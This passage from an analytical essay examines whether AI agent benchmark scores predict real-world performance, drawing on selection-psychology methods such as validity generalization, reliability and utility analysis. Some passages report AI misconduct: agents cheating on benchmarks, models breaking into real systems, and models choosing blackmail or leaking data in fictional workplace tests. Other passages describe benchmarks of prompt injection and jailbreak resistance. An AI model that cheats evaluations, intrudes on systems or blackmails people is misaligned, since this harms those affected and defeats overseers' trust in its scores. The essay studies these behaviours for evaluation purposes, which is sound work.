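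But the reply is a reason to count how often an agent cheats, not to trust its score. An ordinary benchmark records a successful cheat as a solved task, so cheating raises the score. If cheating under test does predict cheating at work, the higher score makes the agent look better when it should look worse. A buyer needs to know both the share of tasks that the agent solved properly and the share on which it cheated. Some misleading scores also aren't evidence about the agent's conduct. When a benchmark gives full marks for an empty file, the grader is at fault, and the agent may simply have failed the task.

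Rates of cheating may not carry over from a benchmark to a company's daily work either, because the two can offer very different opportunities to cheat. When Anthropic reviewed other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

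The UK AISI exercises show why a low rate needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. Neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver an attack on an outsider, so both scored 0%. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly described practical obstacles. A company whose systems put fewer obstacles in the way therefore has more reason to worry about GPT-5.5 than about Opus 5.5.

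## What has been measured so far about agent evaluations

Nobody seems to have published a predictive study of AI agents, which would score several agents on a benchmark, put them to work, and later correlate the scores with how well each agent did the work. Most published correlations are between one test and another. A few newer benchmarks take their tasks from companies or working software projects, and OpenAI has reported how often its agents succeed in real use, but these figures can't show whether higher-scoring agents do better work.

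### One test against another

Ndzomga showed that part of a public benchmark predicts the result on the whole benchmark well. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) found something similar in 287 test runs of a single agent that kept changing. With 50 tests, about a tenth of the full set, the best method estimated the agent's pass rate on the full set with an average error of about 4 percentage points. This can save a developer a lot of computing time, but it predicts a test result rather than performance at real work.

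Rankings agree less when the benchmarks differ. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, cite an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks in which correlations between rankings ranged from .32 to .85. Krsteski and colleagues' ranking correlated at .84 with Epoch AI's, near the top of that range, probably partly because their pool of agents was broad.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes to rank agents by "predictive validity", which it defines as the correlation between rankings on seen and unseen tasks. Selection psychologists use the same term for the correlation between scores on a selection measure and later job performance. If the seen and unseen tasks are similar, they would call the correlation between the two rankings reliability, not validity.

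The paper suggests three ways to choose the unseen tasks. Researchers can hold back a random part of the benchmark, test agents on a different kind of equipment (rank them on chillers, then try them on hydraulic pumps), or reword the tasks without changing their meaning. One of its conditions for concluding that rankings transfer badly is a rank correlation below .85 on at least two of the three. But a short benchmark could meet that condition through noise alone. If each set of tasks has a reliability of .80, the correlation will average about .80 even when the agents' true order is identical on both sets.

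### The competition with a correlation of −.13

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports no new experiments. Its most striking evidence comes from a 2025 competition, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Teams tried to improve an agent that does industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults and writing work orders. Every entry used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. On the planning track, teams could change only how the agent drew up a plan, and on the execution track, they could change only how it carried one out.

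Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organizers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar kinds of equipment. Although 149 teams registered, only 20 planning entries and 13 execution entries reached this comparison. The correlation between public and hidden rankings was .69 for planning and −.13 for execution.

Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance, but thirteen entries are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −.64 to +.45, so the true correlation could match the .33 for human work samples. For planning, the usual approximation gives an interval of about .36 to .87.

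Noise could easily have produced the −.13 correlation. Each scenario was worth 9 percentage points, and the 13 execution entries had only five different public scores. The public leader fell from eight scenarios solved to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven. If the entries' true success rates averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each scenario were an independent attempt, chance would move a score on 11 scenarios by about 15 points, three times the spread in true success rates. The two sets of scores would then correlate only about .10 on average, even if the true ranking were identical on both. With 13 entries, the correlation would be −.13 or lower nearly a quarter of the time, but only about 7% of the time if the true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points.

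The planning track had equally few scenarios and still reached .69, so the explanation also requires the execution entries to have been more alike, which they probably were. When the organizers sorted the code they could obtain, about 88% of the execution code used variants of one strategy: catching a bad intermediate result and working around it. The planning code was much more varied. Similarity among entries is a form of restricted range, which can't by itself turn a positive correlation negative but can bring it close enough to zero that chance could make it negative.

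The organizers added to the problem by choosing each team's best public entry, since the best of several attempts is often a lucky one. This may partly explain why planning scores fell by an average of 11.3 points on the hidden scenarios, though the unfamiliar equipment may also have been harder. Execution scores fell by only 1.4 points.

It is also possible that teams tuned their execution code to the public scenarios and that their ranking really didn't transfer. Thirteen entries are too few to tell. These entries also share one model, whereas a company choosing among agents built on different models has a far more varied set of candidates. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges that it has no data linking rankings to results in deployment, such as how often operators override an agent.

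### What safety benchmarks predict

A developer may also want to know how an agent will behave. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model judges whether agents' recorded actions are safe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to analyse.

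The researchers compared the other three benchmarks with three outside measures. The first was a model's success on 40 customer-service tasks. The second was how often it avoided blackmail and leaking information in 100 decisions set in fictional workplaces. The third was how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

Capable models might do well on everything, so the researchers also gave each model two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. They ranked the models on every measure and used the knowledge ranking to predict both the benchmark ranking and the outside ranking. They then correlated the prediction errors. This partial correlation shows how strongly the two measures are related among models with similar knowledge scores. A positive number in the table means higher scorers were more successful or safer.

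| Predictor | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, no adjustment | +.60 | −.44 | +.08 |
| R-Judge (recognizing safe records) | −.09 | +.37 | −.11 |
| InjecAgent | +.16 | +.28 | +.21 |
| AgentHarm | −.23 | +.13 | +.72 |

Each figure comes from 19 to 21 models. AgentHarm's partial correlation with jailbreak resistance, +.72, is the only one that clearly differs from zero. Its 95% interval, calculated by resampling the companies that made the models, runs from +.17 to +.97. General knowledge, at least as these two tests measure it, can't explain this correlation because it was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance.

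But AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so we would expect their scores to correlate. Robertson and Kandola gave a similar warning about work samples that correlate well with longer work samples. The figure also leaves out two models that couldn't complete AgentHarm's tool-using tasks. If both had scored as very safe, the interval would include zero.

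The study included too few models for the weak correlations elsewhere in the table to show that the benchmarks are useless. It had an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation with task success only if that correlation was about .62 or larger. AgentHarm's −.23, for example, has an interval from −.79 to +.23.

More knowledgeable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking. When the researchers extended the comparison to 40 models, the correlation between knowledge and avoiding those choices weakened from −.44 to −.16. The correlation between knowledge and jailbreak resistance rose from +.08 to +.34 across 41 models. Either change could be due to chance. The researchers didn't run AgentHarm on the added models, so the +.72 correlation hasn't been retested in the larger sample.

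An earlier result from the same project shows that a correlation based on a handful of models can be misleading. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognizing safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −.64), which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative.

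They also found a fault in R-Judge's main score, F1. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of .527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of .690. That F1 is higher than that of five of the 21 models, even though those five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A company that chose a monitor by F1 could end up with one that flags every record.

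All three outside measures are tests too, and Wang, Han and colleagues say that none of them estimates harm in deployment.

### Tasks from production

Some benchmarks come closer to deployment by using tasks from it. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. The tasks keep features that benchmark builders often remove, such as vague instructions and information scattered across several documents. Experts from the field helped set the scoring criteria.

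Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored highest, with 64.41 out of 100, but the same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. Average scores ranged from 62.0 for technology research to 30.0 for human resources, so a company that wants to automate human resources work would learn little from the overall score. An average over 94 tasks is also fairly imprecise. If task scores have a standard deviation of 35 points, its 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way.

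A score of 64.41 out of 100 can't by itself establish the large gap between research and production that Lu and colleagues infer from it. They would need to compare it with the same agents' scores on ordinary benchmarks with equally difficult tasks. To find out whether *AlphaEval* predicts performance at the seven companies, someone would also have to record how the agents did there after the test.

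*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap more directly. Its 53 tasks come from changes that developers merged into SGLang, open-source software that runs language models and delivers their answers to users. Eleven models attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 75%, and the weakest model scored 35%.

For 19 of the tasks, the grading includes end-to-end tests, which start a server with a real model and send it requests as a user would. The other tests mostly check parts of the software separately. Williams and colleagues scored the same 627 patches with and without the end-to-end tests. The pass rate was 69.4% without them and 45.9% with them, a gap of 23.4 points before rounding (95% interval 13.4 to 34.4). About a third of the patches that passed all the other tests failed when the whole system ran. In one task, adding support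 for Google's Gemma 4, 16 of 33 patches passed every other test but didn't serve the model correctly.

Removing tests of any kind can only raise a pass rate, so Williams and colleagues ran a control. In 12 tasks, they repeatedly compared the effect of removing 38 end-to-end tests with that of removing 38 matched tests of other kinds. Removing the end-to-end tests let an average of 16.1 more patches pass, compared with 8.0 for the others. End-to-end tests therefore seem to catch more faults than the same number of other tests. But across all 396 patches, the difference is only 2.1 percentage points, and its interval, −0.5 to 4.3, includes zero. Because the control removed only a small part of the 276 end-to-end tests, its result doesn't replace the larger gap of 23.4 points, though it suggests that some of that gap comes simply from having more tests.

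The local tests overstated how often each of the 11 models' code would work. That doesn't show whether the tests ranked the models correctly.

Even the end-to-end tests don't fully reproduce deployment conditions. They run on at most one GPU, whereas large services use many, and they don't include requests from real users. Williams and colleagues also point out that the tests can't replace review by maintainers. In METR's study, maintainers accepted far fewer patches than passed automated tests.

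### OpenAI's records of real use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company collected data on coding agents doing real work for its researchers. An AI classifier judges whether the agents succeeded at each task and estimates how long the task would have taken a person, as a measure of difficulty.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models.

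*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate. But if the 25% counts only unaided successes, some of the other tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. Such interventions were common earlier in the year. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one.

The September figures also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

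These records are much closer to the criterion a buyer cares about than another benchmark would be. But they can't show whether benchmarks predict that criterion, because the published rates combine results from whatever agents the researchers were using at the time. A validity coefficient needs a separate success rate for each of several agents, along with the score each one got beforehand. Benchmark scores also rose in 2026, but comparing March with October doesn't help, because with only two dates, any two measures that both rise have a correlation of 1.

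The rise from 23% to 46% also has several possible causes besides better models. Harnesses may have improved, and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. The September report found that the mix of tasks had changed during the year, with technical help and monitoring growing notably. Suppose agents did only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and their success rates stayed at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grew from 30% to 50% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 52%, even though the agents were no better at either kind of task.

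The 25% is not directly comparable with the 75% that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored on *SWE-Serve*, which also tests inference and serving code. The tasks, the software and probably the models are different, and the OpenAI figure depends on a classifier's judgement rather than on fixed tests. The 50-point gap therefore doesn't show how much the benchmark overstates success in real work. Even a matched pair would provide only one data point for a correlation.

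### How many predictive studies there are

No published study appears to have scored a set of agents, measured their performance in deployment and correlated the two. The table shows how close the existing evidence comes to this.

| Evidence | Predictor | Criterion | Agents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, Shyalika and colleagues | Public scenarios | Hidden scenarios | 20 for planning, 13 for execution |
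| Wang, Han and colleagues | Safety benchmarks | Other tests | 19 to 21 |
| Lu and colleagues | None | Tasks from companies | 14 |
| Williams and colleagues | Tests without end-to-end checks | The same tests with end-to-end checks | 11 |
| METR's maintainer review | Automated tests | Maintainers' verdicts on the same patches | 5 |
| OpenAI | None | Estimated success on researchers' tasks | Combined |

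METR's review used a criterion from real projects, but the maintainers applied it to the same patches that the benchmark had scored. This is like having a second examiner mark an applicant's repair exercise when the employer wants to know how well she will do the job the following year.

Selection psychologists rarely meet the standard themselves, and nearly all the studies behind the .33 validity estimate for work samples were concurrent. A concurrent study of agents would also be easier, because a company could run a benchmark on the agents it already uses and compare the scores with its records of their work. No published study seems to have done that either.

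One reason may be that the people who have benchmark scores are usually not the people who have records of real work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies had no benchmark set for their agents. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. In a survey of 27 AI product companies, Lu and colleagues found that 63% had little confidence that a model update would improve their products, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

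A/B tests could supply the measure of performance at work that is missing from predictive studies, especially if companies assign versions at random. A company would only have to score each version on a benchmark before the test began and keep both sets of results. A study needs about 70 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .33, and more if many of them are variants of the same model. Krsteski and colleagues have benchmark results for ten times that number, but a company that tests one new version a month would take almost six years to reach 70 unless it pooled results with others.

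## Carrying validity from one setting to another

If several companies pooled their A/B tests, they might find that a coding benchmark correlates .33 with performance at work. Another company, with different software and different reviewers, would have to decide whether to rely on that figure or run its own study. For about fifty years, selection psychologists told employers in this position to run their own study, but many of these psychologists later changed their minds.

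### Why validity seemed to depend on the workplace

The old advice came from a theory called situational specificity, which held that a test's validity depends on the workplace, even when the jobs look identical. The theory prevailed from about 1925 into the 1970s, according to *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011). Psychologists believed it because studies of the same test in similar jobs kept producing different correlations. The usual explanation was that what counts as good performance differs slightly between workplaces, in ways job analysts can't detect.

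In 1977 Schmidt and Hunter proposed another reason for the varying results, which was that most of the studies were small. Suppose a test correlates exactly .20 with supervisors' ratings in every workplace, and each study covers 50 employees. By chance alone, one study in forty would find a correlation below −.08, and one in forty would find one above .45. Only about 28% would find a statistically significant correlation. A reviewer who counted the significant results would conclude that the test works in some workplaces and fails in most.

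To check this explanation, a researcher calculates how much the correlations vary across studies and subtracts the variance that chance would produce. For studies of N people with an average correlation of r̄, the chance variance is about

(1 − r̄²)² / (N − 1)

She also allows for other artifacts, meaning features of a study that distort its result, such as noisier ratings or a narrower range of scores in some workplaces. Any remaining variance may reflect real differences between workplaces.

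DeGeest and Schmidt describe 16 studies of a clerical test, each with 30 to 323 people. The correlations ranged from .02 to .39, and only half were statistically significant. Sampling error accounted for 98% of the variance in these correlations. After correction, the average validity was .32, with a standard deviation of only .01. The evidence doesn't support such a precise standard deviation, because 16 studies give only a rough idea of how much correlations vary. By my calculation, which makes the usual assumption of normality, the true standard deviation could be as high as .15.

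The 425 GATB studies that Hunter and Hunter analysed are stronger evidence, and most of the variation among those was also sampling error.

Schmidt and Hunter concluded that an employer can sometimes use a test in a new workplace without studying it there first. Psychologists call this validity generalization. Schmidt (1993) adds that the older practice of running a small study in each workplace couldn't have worked, because such a study can't accurately measure how well a test predicts performance there. An employer who finds a correlation of .05 between test scores and job performance among her 50 employees should usually give more weight to the average of earlier studies than to her own result.

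### What a credibility interval promises

For some selection methods, including employment interviews, a good deal of variance was left over. When researchers looked for the cause in interviews, they found that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones.

Psychologists describe the leftover variation with a credibility interval. The 80% interval, whose lower end appeared in the table of selection methods, is the average validity plus or minus 1.28 standard deviations. It stays wide if validity really varies, unlike a confidence interval, which describes how precisely researchers know the average and so shrinks as studies accumulate. For structured interviews, with an average of .42 and a standard deviation of .19, the 80% credibility interval runs from .18 to .66. For work samples it is narrower, from .21 to .45.

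Much of the leftover variance seems to reflect real differences. Dismissing it means assuming that it comes from uncorrected artifacts, such as calculation errors. Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017), in *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability*, tested that assumption on 741 averages from 24 meta-analytic articles. They coded how specific each average was, so that an average for one kind of interview in one kind of job, for instance, counted as more specific than an average for all interviews. The leftover variance fell by 73.1% as the averages became more specific.

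A drop of that size roughly halves the standard deviation. For structured interviews, it would narrow the interval to between .29 and .55. But the narrower interval would apply only to one kind of interview or job and would rest on fewer studies. Tett and colleagues found that only 4.6% of the 741 averages met a rigorous standard for generalizing.

Schmidt, Viswesvaran and colleagues (2017), in *A Failed Challenge to Validity Generalization*, reply that they generalize the whole distribution of validities, so nobody should have expected the average to hold everywhere. They claim that most or all of the distribution is positive and useful. Structured interviews easily meet that standard, since their validity should exceed .18 in nine out of ten settings.

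The reply is enough for an employer who is deciding between a structured interview and no selection method. It helps less if the interview costs ten times as much as a written test, because she then needs to know whether the interview's validity in her firm is nearer .18 or .66, and she can't learn that from the average.

### Twenty models are too few

The first validity studies of agents will probably disagree as much as the old studies of employees did. To see how much, convert the correlation r to

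z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a nearly normal distribution and a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. An observed correlation of .33 among 20 models has a 95% interval from about −.13 to .67. One company could find that a benchmark is useless and another that it is excellent, although its validity is the same at both. The figure of 70 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .33 comes from the same formula.

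That figure assumes independent models. Developers release models in families that share data and training methods, so members of a family tend to have similar scores and similar performance. If each family has m members, which correlate a with one another on the benchmark and b at work, then n models are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

independent ones. Twenty models in four families of five, with a and b both .70, are worth about seven. The interval around .33 then runs from about −.58 to .87, and a study would need about 200 models to match 70 independent ones.

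Pooling studies also helps less with AI agents than it did with employees. Each employer had different workers, so each new workplace added people to the sample. If ten companies deploy the same 20 models, pooling their data gives ten sets of performance records but still only 20 models. The combined result would describe those 20 well but could still be wrong about the next 20.

### One task is a weak guide to the next

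A study with enough models can still fail if the test is too short. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed two of the military's hands-on tests. In one, 26 Navy machinist's mates did 11 tasks in a ship's engine room. In the other, 150 Marine riflemen did 35 tasks, such as installing a telephone set and measuring distances on a map. Two examiners marked every task.

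The researchers used generalizability theory, which splits the variance in scores by source. Some people do better on every task, and some tasks are harder for everyone. Person and task also interact, so someone who is good at one task may be bad at another.

| Source of variance | Machinist's mates | Riflemen |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent differences between people | 14% | 9% |
| Interaction of person and task | 60% | 55% |
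| Task difficulty and everything else | 26% | 36% |

The main problem was the interaction between person and task, while disagreement between examiners contributed almost nothing. Performance on one task correlated only about .19 with performance on another for the machinist's mates, and .12 for the riflemen.

If P is the variance between people and I is the variance from the interaction, the reliability of a ranking based on n tasks is

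P / (P + I/n)

For the machinist's mates, one task gives .14/(.14 + .60), or .19, and 17 tasks give .80. The riflemen needed about 35 tasks to reach .80. Estimating how well someone would do across the whole job takes more tasks than ranking people does, because a test may happen to contain easy tasks. For the machinist's mates, that estimate would take about 25 tasks.

A short test therefore measures ability imprecisely, even when the candidate's ability never changes. If a perfectly reliable test would correlate .50 with job performance, a single task with a reliability of .19 would correlate only .22 with it.

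Some of this apparent unevenness across tasks may come from performance that changes from one occasion to the next. Shavelson and colleagues also had 26 schoolchildren do two science experiments in May and again in October. The largest share of the variance, 59%, came from children who did relatively better on one experiment in May and on the other in October. Testers who give each task only once can't tell such changes from a lasting strength or weakness at a particular task. A 1999 re-analysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, concluded that both contributed to the variation in scores.

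Researchers can separate inconsistency from lack of ability more easily in agents than in people, because agents can repeat a task from a clean start. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran every task four times. On 45 coding tasks from SWE-bench, one agent solved 82% at least once, but its average success rate was 63%. If the agent had attempted each task only once, some of its inconsistency would have looked like a lack of ability.

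Careful selection can reduce the number of tasks a developer needs. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) spread their selection across categories such as software project and description length. In one case, they used 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to estimate an agent's success rate on the full set, with an error of 0.8 percentage points. This cut the cost from $225 to $47.

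### When more tasks stop helping

A benchmark with 500 tasks may rank agents reliably on its own kind of work and badly on other kinds. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies generalizability theory to rankings across six benchmarks, and treats any change in a model's standing between benchmarks as error. The harness can be added in the same way. Let M be the variance between models, B the interaction of model and benchmark, and H the interaction of model and harness. With plenty of tasks in each benchmark, the reliability of a model's average over b benchmarks and h harnesses is about

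M / (M + B/b + H/h)

If M, B and H are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, reliability with one benchmark and one harness can't exceed .50, however many tasks the benchmark has. Using six benchmarks raises that limit to .69, and using three harnesses as well raises it to .82.

Real leaderboards seem to have large interactions too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the interaction of model and task was larger than the overall differences between models, and that the same was true of harnesses. It suggests that developers choose a model and harness for each task instead of for a whole benchmark. That makes sense if a company has enough evidence about each task, but few companies will have that much evidence.

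### The model or the model with its harness

Zhang and colleagues show how much an agent's success depends on the pairing of model and harness. They tested every combination of four models and four harnesses on the same tasks. The table shows average success rates on the 45 coding tasks, in percent.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
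| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

About a third of the variance among these 16 scores is associated with the model, a third with the harness, and a third with the particular pairing of the two. Chance explains little of the pairing's share, because each score averages 180 attempts. MiniMax M3 solves almost twice as many tasks as DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview in OpenCode, but fewer in Codex CLI.

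The best harness for a model also changes with the work. Kimi K2.7 scored 48.9% in OpenCode and 10.6% in Codex CLI on the coding tasks, but on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long inputs, it scored 27.7% in OpenCode and 54.0% in Codex CLI. These gaps are larger than most that Liu and Han found, so how much the harness matters probably varies a good deal with the models chosen.

An agent can score low without visibly breaking down, so a company that monitors only crashes may choose a much worse agent. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work lasting several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 12 out of 100 in Codex CLI, even though every run ended normally with a result the grader could read. It scored 70 in OpenCode, where 12% of runs did not end that way.

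Any correlation between benchmark and work performance therefore applies only to the pairings of model and harness in the study. If researchers tested every model in OpenCode, a company that uses Codex CLI can't assume that the same models will do best. Some findings do carry over. Zhang and colleagues chose a harness using two models and tested it on a third, repeating this with each of three models as the third. They picked OpenCode every time, and it was the best choice for two of the models and close to the best for the other. Three models are very few, but this suggests that a harness's average across models is a better guide than its result with one.

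### How long the evidence lasts

Validity can also decline over time, as it did for the biodata scoring keys that Hunter and Hunter described. Even within one group of employees, a test may become less accurate as some people learn faster than others. If each year's performance correlates .80 with the previous year's, and the test predicts later performance only through first-year performance, a validity of .33 in the first year falls to .26 in the second and .21 in the third.

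An employee remains the same person, but a developer may replace a model within months, and a company may change the prompt or the tools between replacements. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* concludes that researchers must re-estimate reliability as the agents change. For tests in which people may use AI, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly advises repeating the estimates of what the AI can do alone after any change of model.

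An agent's benchmark score and work record are of limited use once a new version replaces it. But the correlation between benchmark scores and work performance can still hold when every agent is new, just as an employer can keep using the same test on new applicants. The correlation can no longer be relied on when the new agents differ in a way that changes it, for example because they saw the benchmark tasks in training or because nearly all of them now pass.

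That can happen quickly. If a predictive study had begun when OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro and had collected a year of performance records, OpenAI would have withdrawn the recommendation before the study ended.

### Whether agents have a general ability

People and agents may differ most in how their abilities are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests share general mental ability. This shared ability helps explain why a test can predict performance on parts of a job that it never samples. DeGeest and Schmidt cite validities for general mental ability ranging from .39 in unskilled jobs to .74 in the most demanding ones. Sackett and colleagues would put these figures much lower, but they also find that the validity is usually positive.

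A test that predicts an agent's performance in one setting may not predict it in another. A developer can train a model heavily on coding, where computers can check the answers, without improving its customer service as much.

Some evidence points to a general ability. Rankings on the six agent benchmarks that Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues mention all correlated positively with one another. In the study by Wang, Han and colleagues, models with more general knowledge did better at customer-service tasks. But pooling strong and weak models, or old and new ones, inflates such correlations.

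The 16 combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested are closer to a current shortlist. Their published scores give the following correlations between benchmarks.

| | Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | VitaBench (customer services) | LOCA-Bench (long inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (coding) | .50 | .53 | −.06 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | | .37 | .16 |
| VitaBench | | | .19 |

The six correlations average .28 and five are positive, so there may be a weak general ability. The 16 combinations include only four models, so another set of models could easily give a different average.

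With a correlation of .28, the formula given earlier implies that even a perfect measure of a quarter of a job would correlate only .54 with performance on the whole job.

The military tests showed that people's performance is also uneven across tasks, but much of that unevenness averages out over a few dozen tasks from the same job. The benchmark scores in the table already average dozens or hundreds of tasks, so the remaining unevenness is between kinds of work, and adding more coding tasks won't remove it. The comparison is a little unfair to agents, because these benchmarks differ from one another more than the tasks within one military job do.

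Unevenness here means that the ranking of agents changes from one kind of work to another. The gap between monitoring and serving code in OpenAI's records doesn't show this, because serving code may be harder for every agent.

### Building a forecast from the parts of a job

If a single benchmark can't represent a whole job, a company could try to forecast performance on each part separately. Selection psychologists developed such a method, called synthetic validity, for employers who can't run a full study, often because they have too few workers in any one job. They divide jobs into components, use data from many jobs to estimate how well a test predicts performance on each component, and then combine the estimates for the components that make up a new job.

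In *Validation Is Like Motor Oil*, Johnson, Steel and colleagues (2010) describe two main versions, job component validity and the job requirements matrix. They consider the approach practical and defensible but say employers seldom use it. They propose a large database from which researchers could build prediction equations for jobs across the US economy.

The calculation for agents would be the same. Suppose a benchmark correlates .40 with fixing bugs, .20 with reviewing code and .10 with writing documentation, and that performance on any two of these correlates .30. If the three components have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in the job, and all have the same spread, the benchmark's correlation with overall performance is

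(.40w₁ + .20w₂ + .10w₃) / √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + .60(w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃))

The validity is .37 for a company whose work is 50% bug fixing, 30% review and 20% documentation, and .25 for one whose work is 20% bug fixing, 30% review and 50% documentation. Neither company needs a full study of its own, as long as the component correlations hold in both places. The section "Using an imperfect test to decide on deployment" returns to the choice of weights for a particular firm's tasks.

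This would make better use of scarce data, because every company that uses agents for code review could contribute to the estimate for code review, whatever else its agents do. It would still need records of how agents performed at work on each component and which harness each agent used. It also assumes that a job is the sum of its parts, which is often untrue in software. Many patches in *SWE-Serve* failed only when the whole system ran, so a forecast for an agent that works from start to finish needs at least one component that tests the assembled result.

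## Using an imperfect test to decide on deployment

A company often has to choose an agent before there is enough evidence to forecast its performance well. It may have only a benchmark score, and nobody has measured how strongly such scores correlate with performance in deployment. If the correlation is .33, as it is for human work samples, whether the score is worth using depends on how many candidates the company can choose from, how much they differ, and how much damage a bad choice would do.

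### How many of those chosen will be good enough

In the 1930s, psychologists commonly judged a test by how much it reduced the error in predicting each person's performance. That reduction is 1 − √(1 − r²), which is 13% at r = .50 and about 6% at r = .33. In *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, Taylor and Russell (1939) argued that this measure had made people too pessimistic about tests. An employer needs to fill her vacancies with people who can do the job, and she can do that without predicting everyone's performance exactly.

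Their tables show what share of the people hired will be satisfactory, given the test's validity, the base rate (the share who would be satisfactory without the test) and the selection ratio (the share of applicants hired). This is part of the row for a validity of .35 and a base rate of 50%.

| Share of applicants hired | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
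| Satisfactory among those hired | 78% | 74% | 70% | 66% | 61% | 57% | 53% |

The same test is much more useful to an employer who can turn most applicants away. Taylor and Russell point out that a test with a validity of .50 helps an employer hiring the top 20% of applicants more than a perfect test helps one hiring 65%.

How much a test helps also depends on the base rate, the share of people who would be satisfactory without it. If the base rate is 5%, hiring the top-scoring tenth nearly triples the success rate to 14%, but six out of seven hires are still unsatisfactory. If the base rate is 95%, no test can add more than 5 percentage points.

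### What a better choice is worth

The tables treat a barely satisfactory worker and an outstanding one as equally good. A later formula, the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser model, puts a money value on the difference. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, trace it to Brogden's work in 1949, to which Cronbach and Gleser added the cost of testing. With a term for how long people stay, which Hunter and Hunter include, the gain over hiring at random is

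ΔU = Nₛ × T × r × SD_Y × Z̄ − N × C

| Term | Hiring people | Choosing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| ΔU | Gain in money over choosing at random | The same |
| Nₛ × T | Number hired, times the average years they stay | Tasks the agent does before the company replaces it |
| r | Validity of the test | Validity of the benchmark |
| SD_Y | Standard deviation, across applicants, of the yearly value of their work | Standard deviation, across candidates, of the value of their work per task |
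| Z̄ | Average test score of those hired, in standard deviations above the applicants' average | The same for the chosen agent |
| N × C | Number tested, times the cost of testing each | The same |

SD_Y is the hardest term to estimate. Researchers can ask supervisors what a worker at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles produces in a year, but Cabrera and Raju report that supervisors often give very different answers. Many instead use 40% of salary, which Schmidt and Hunter consider a minimum.

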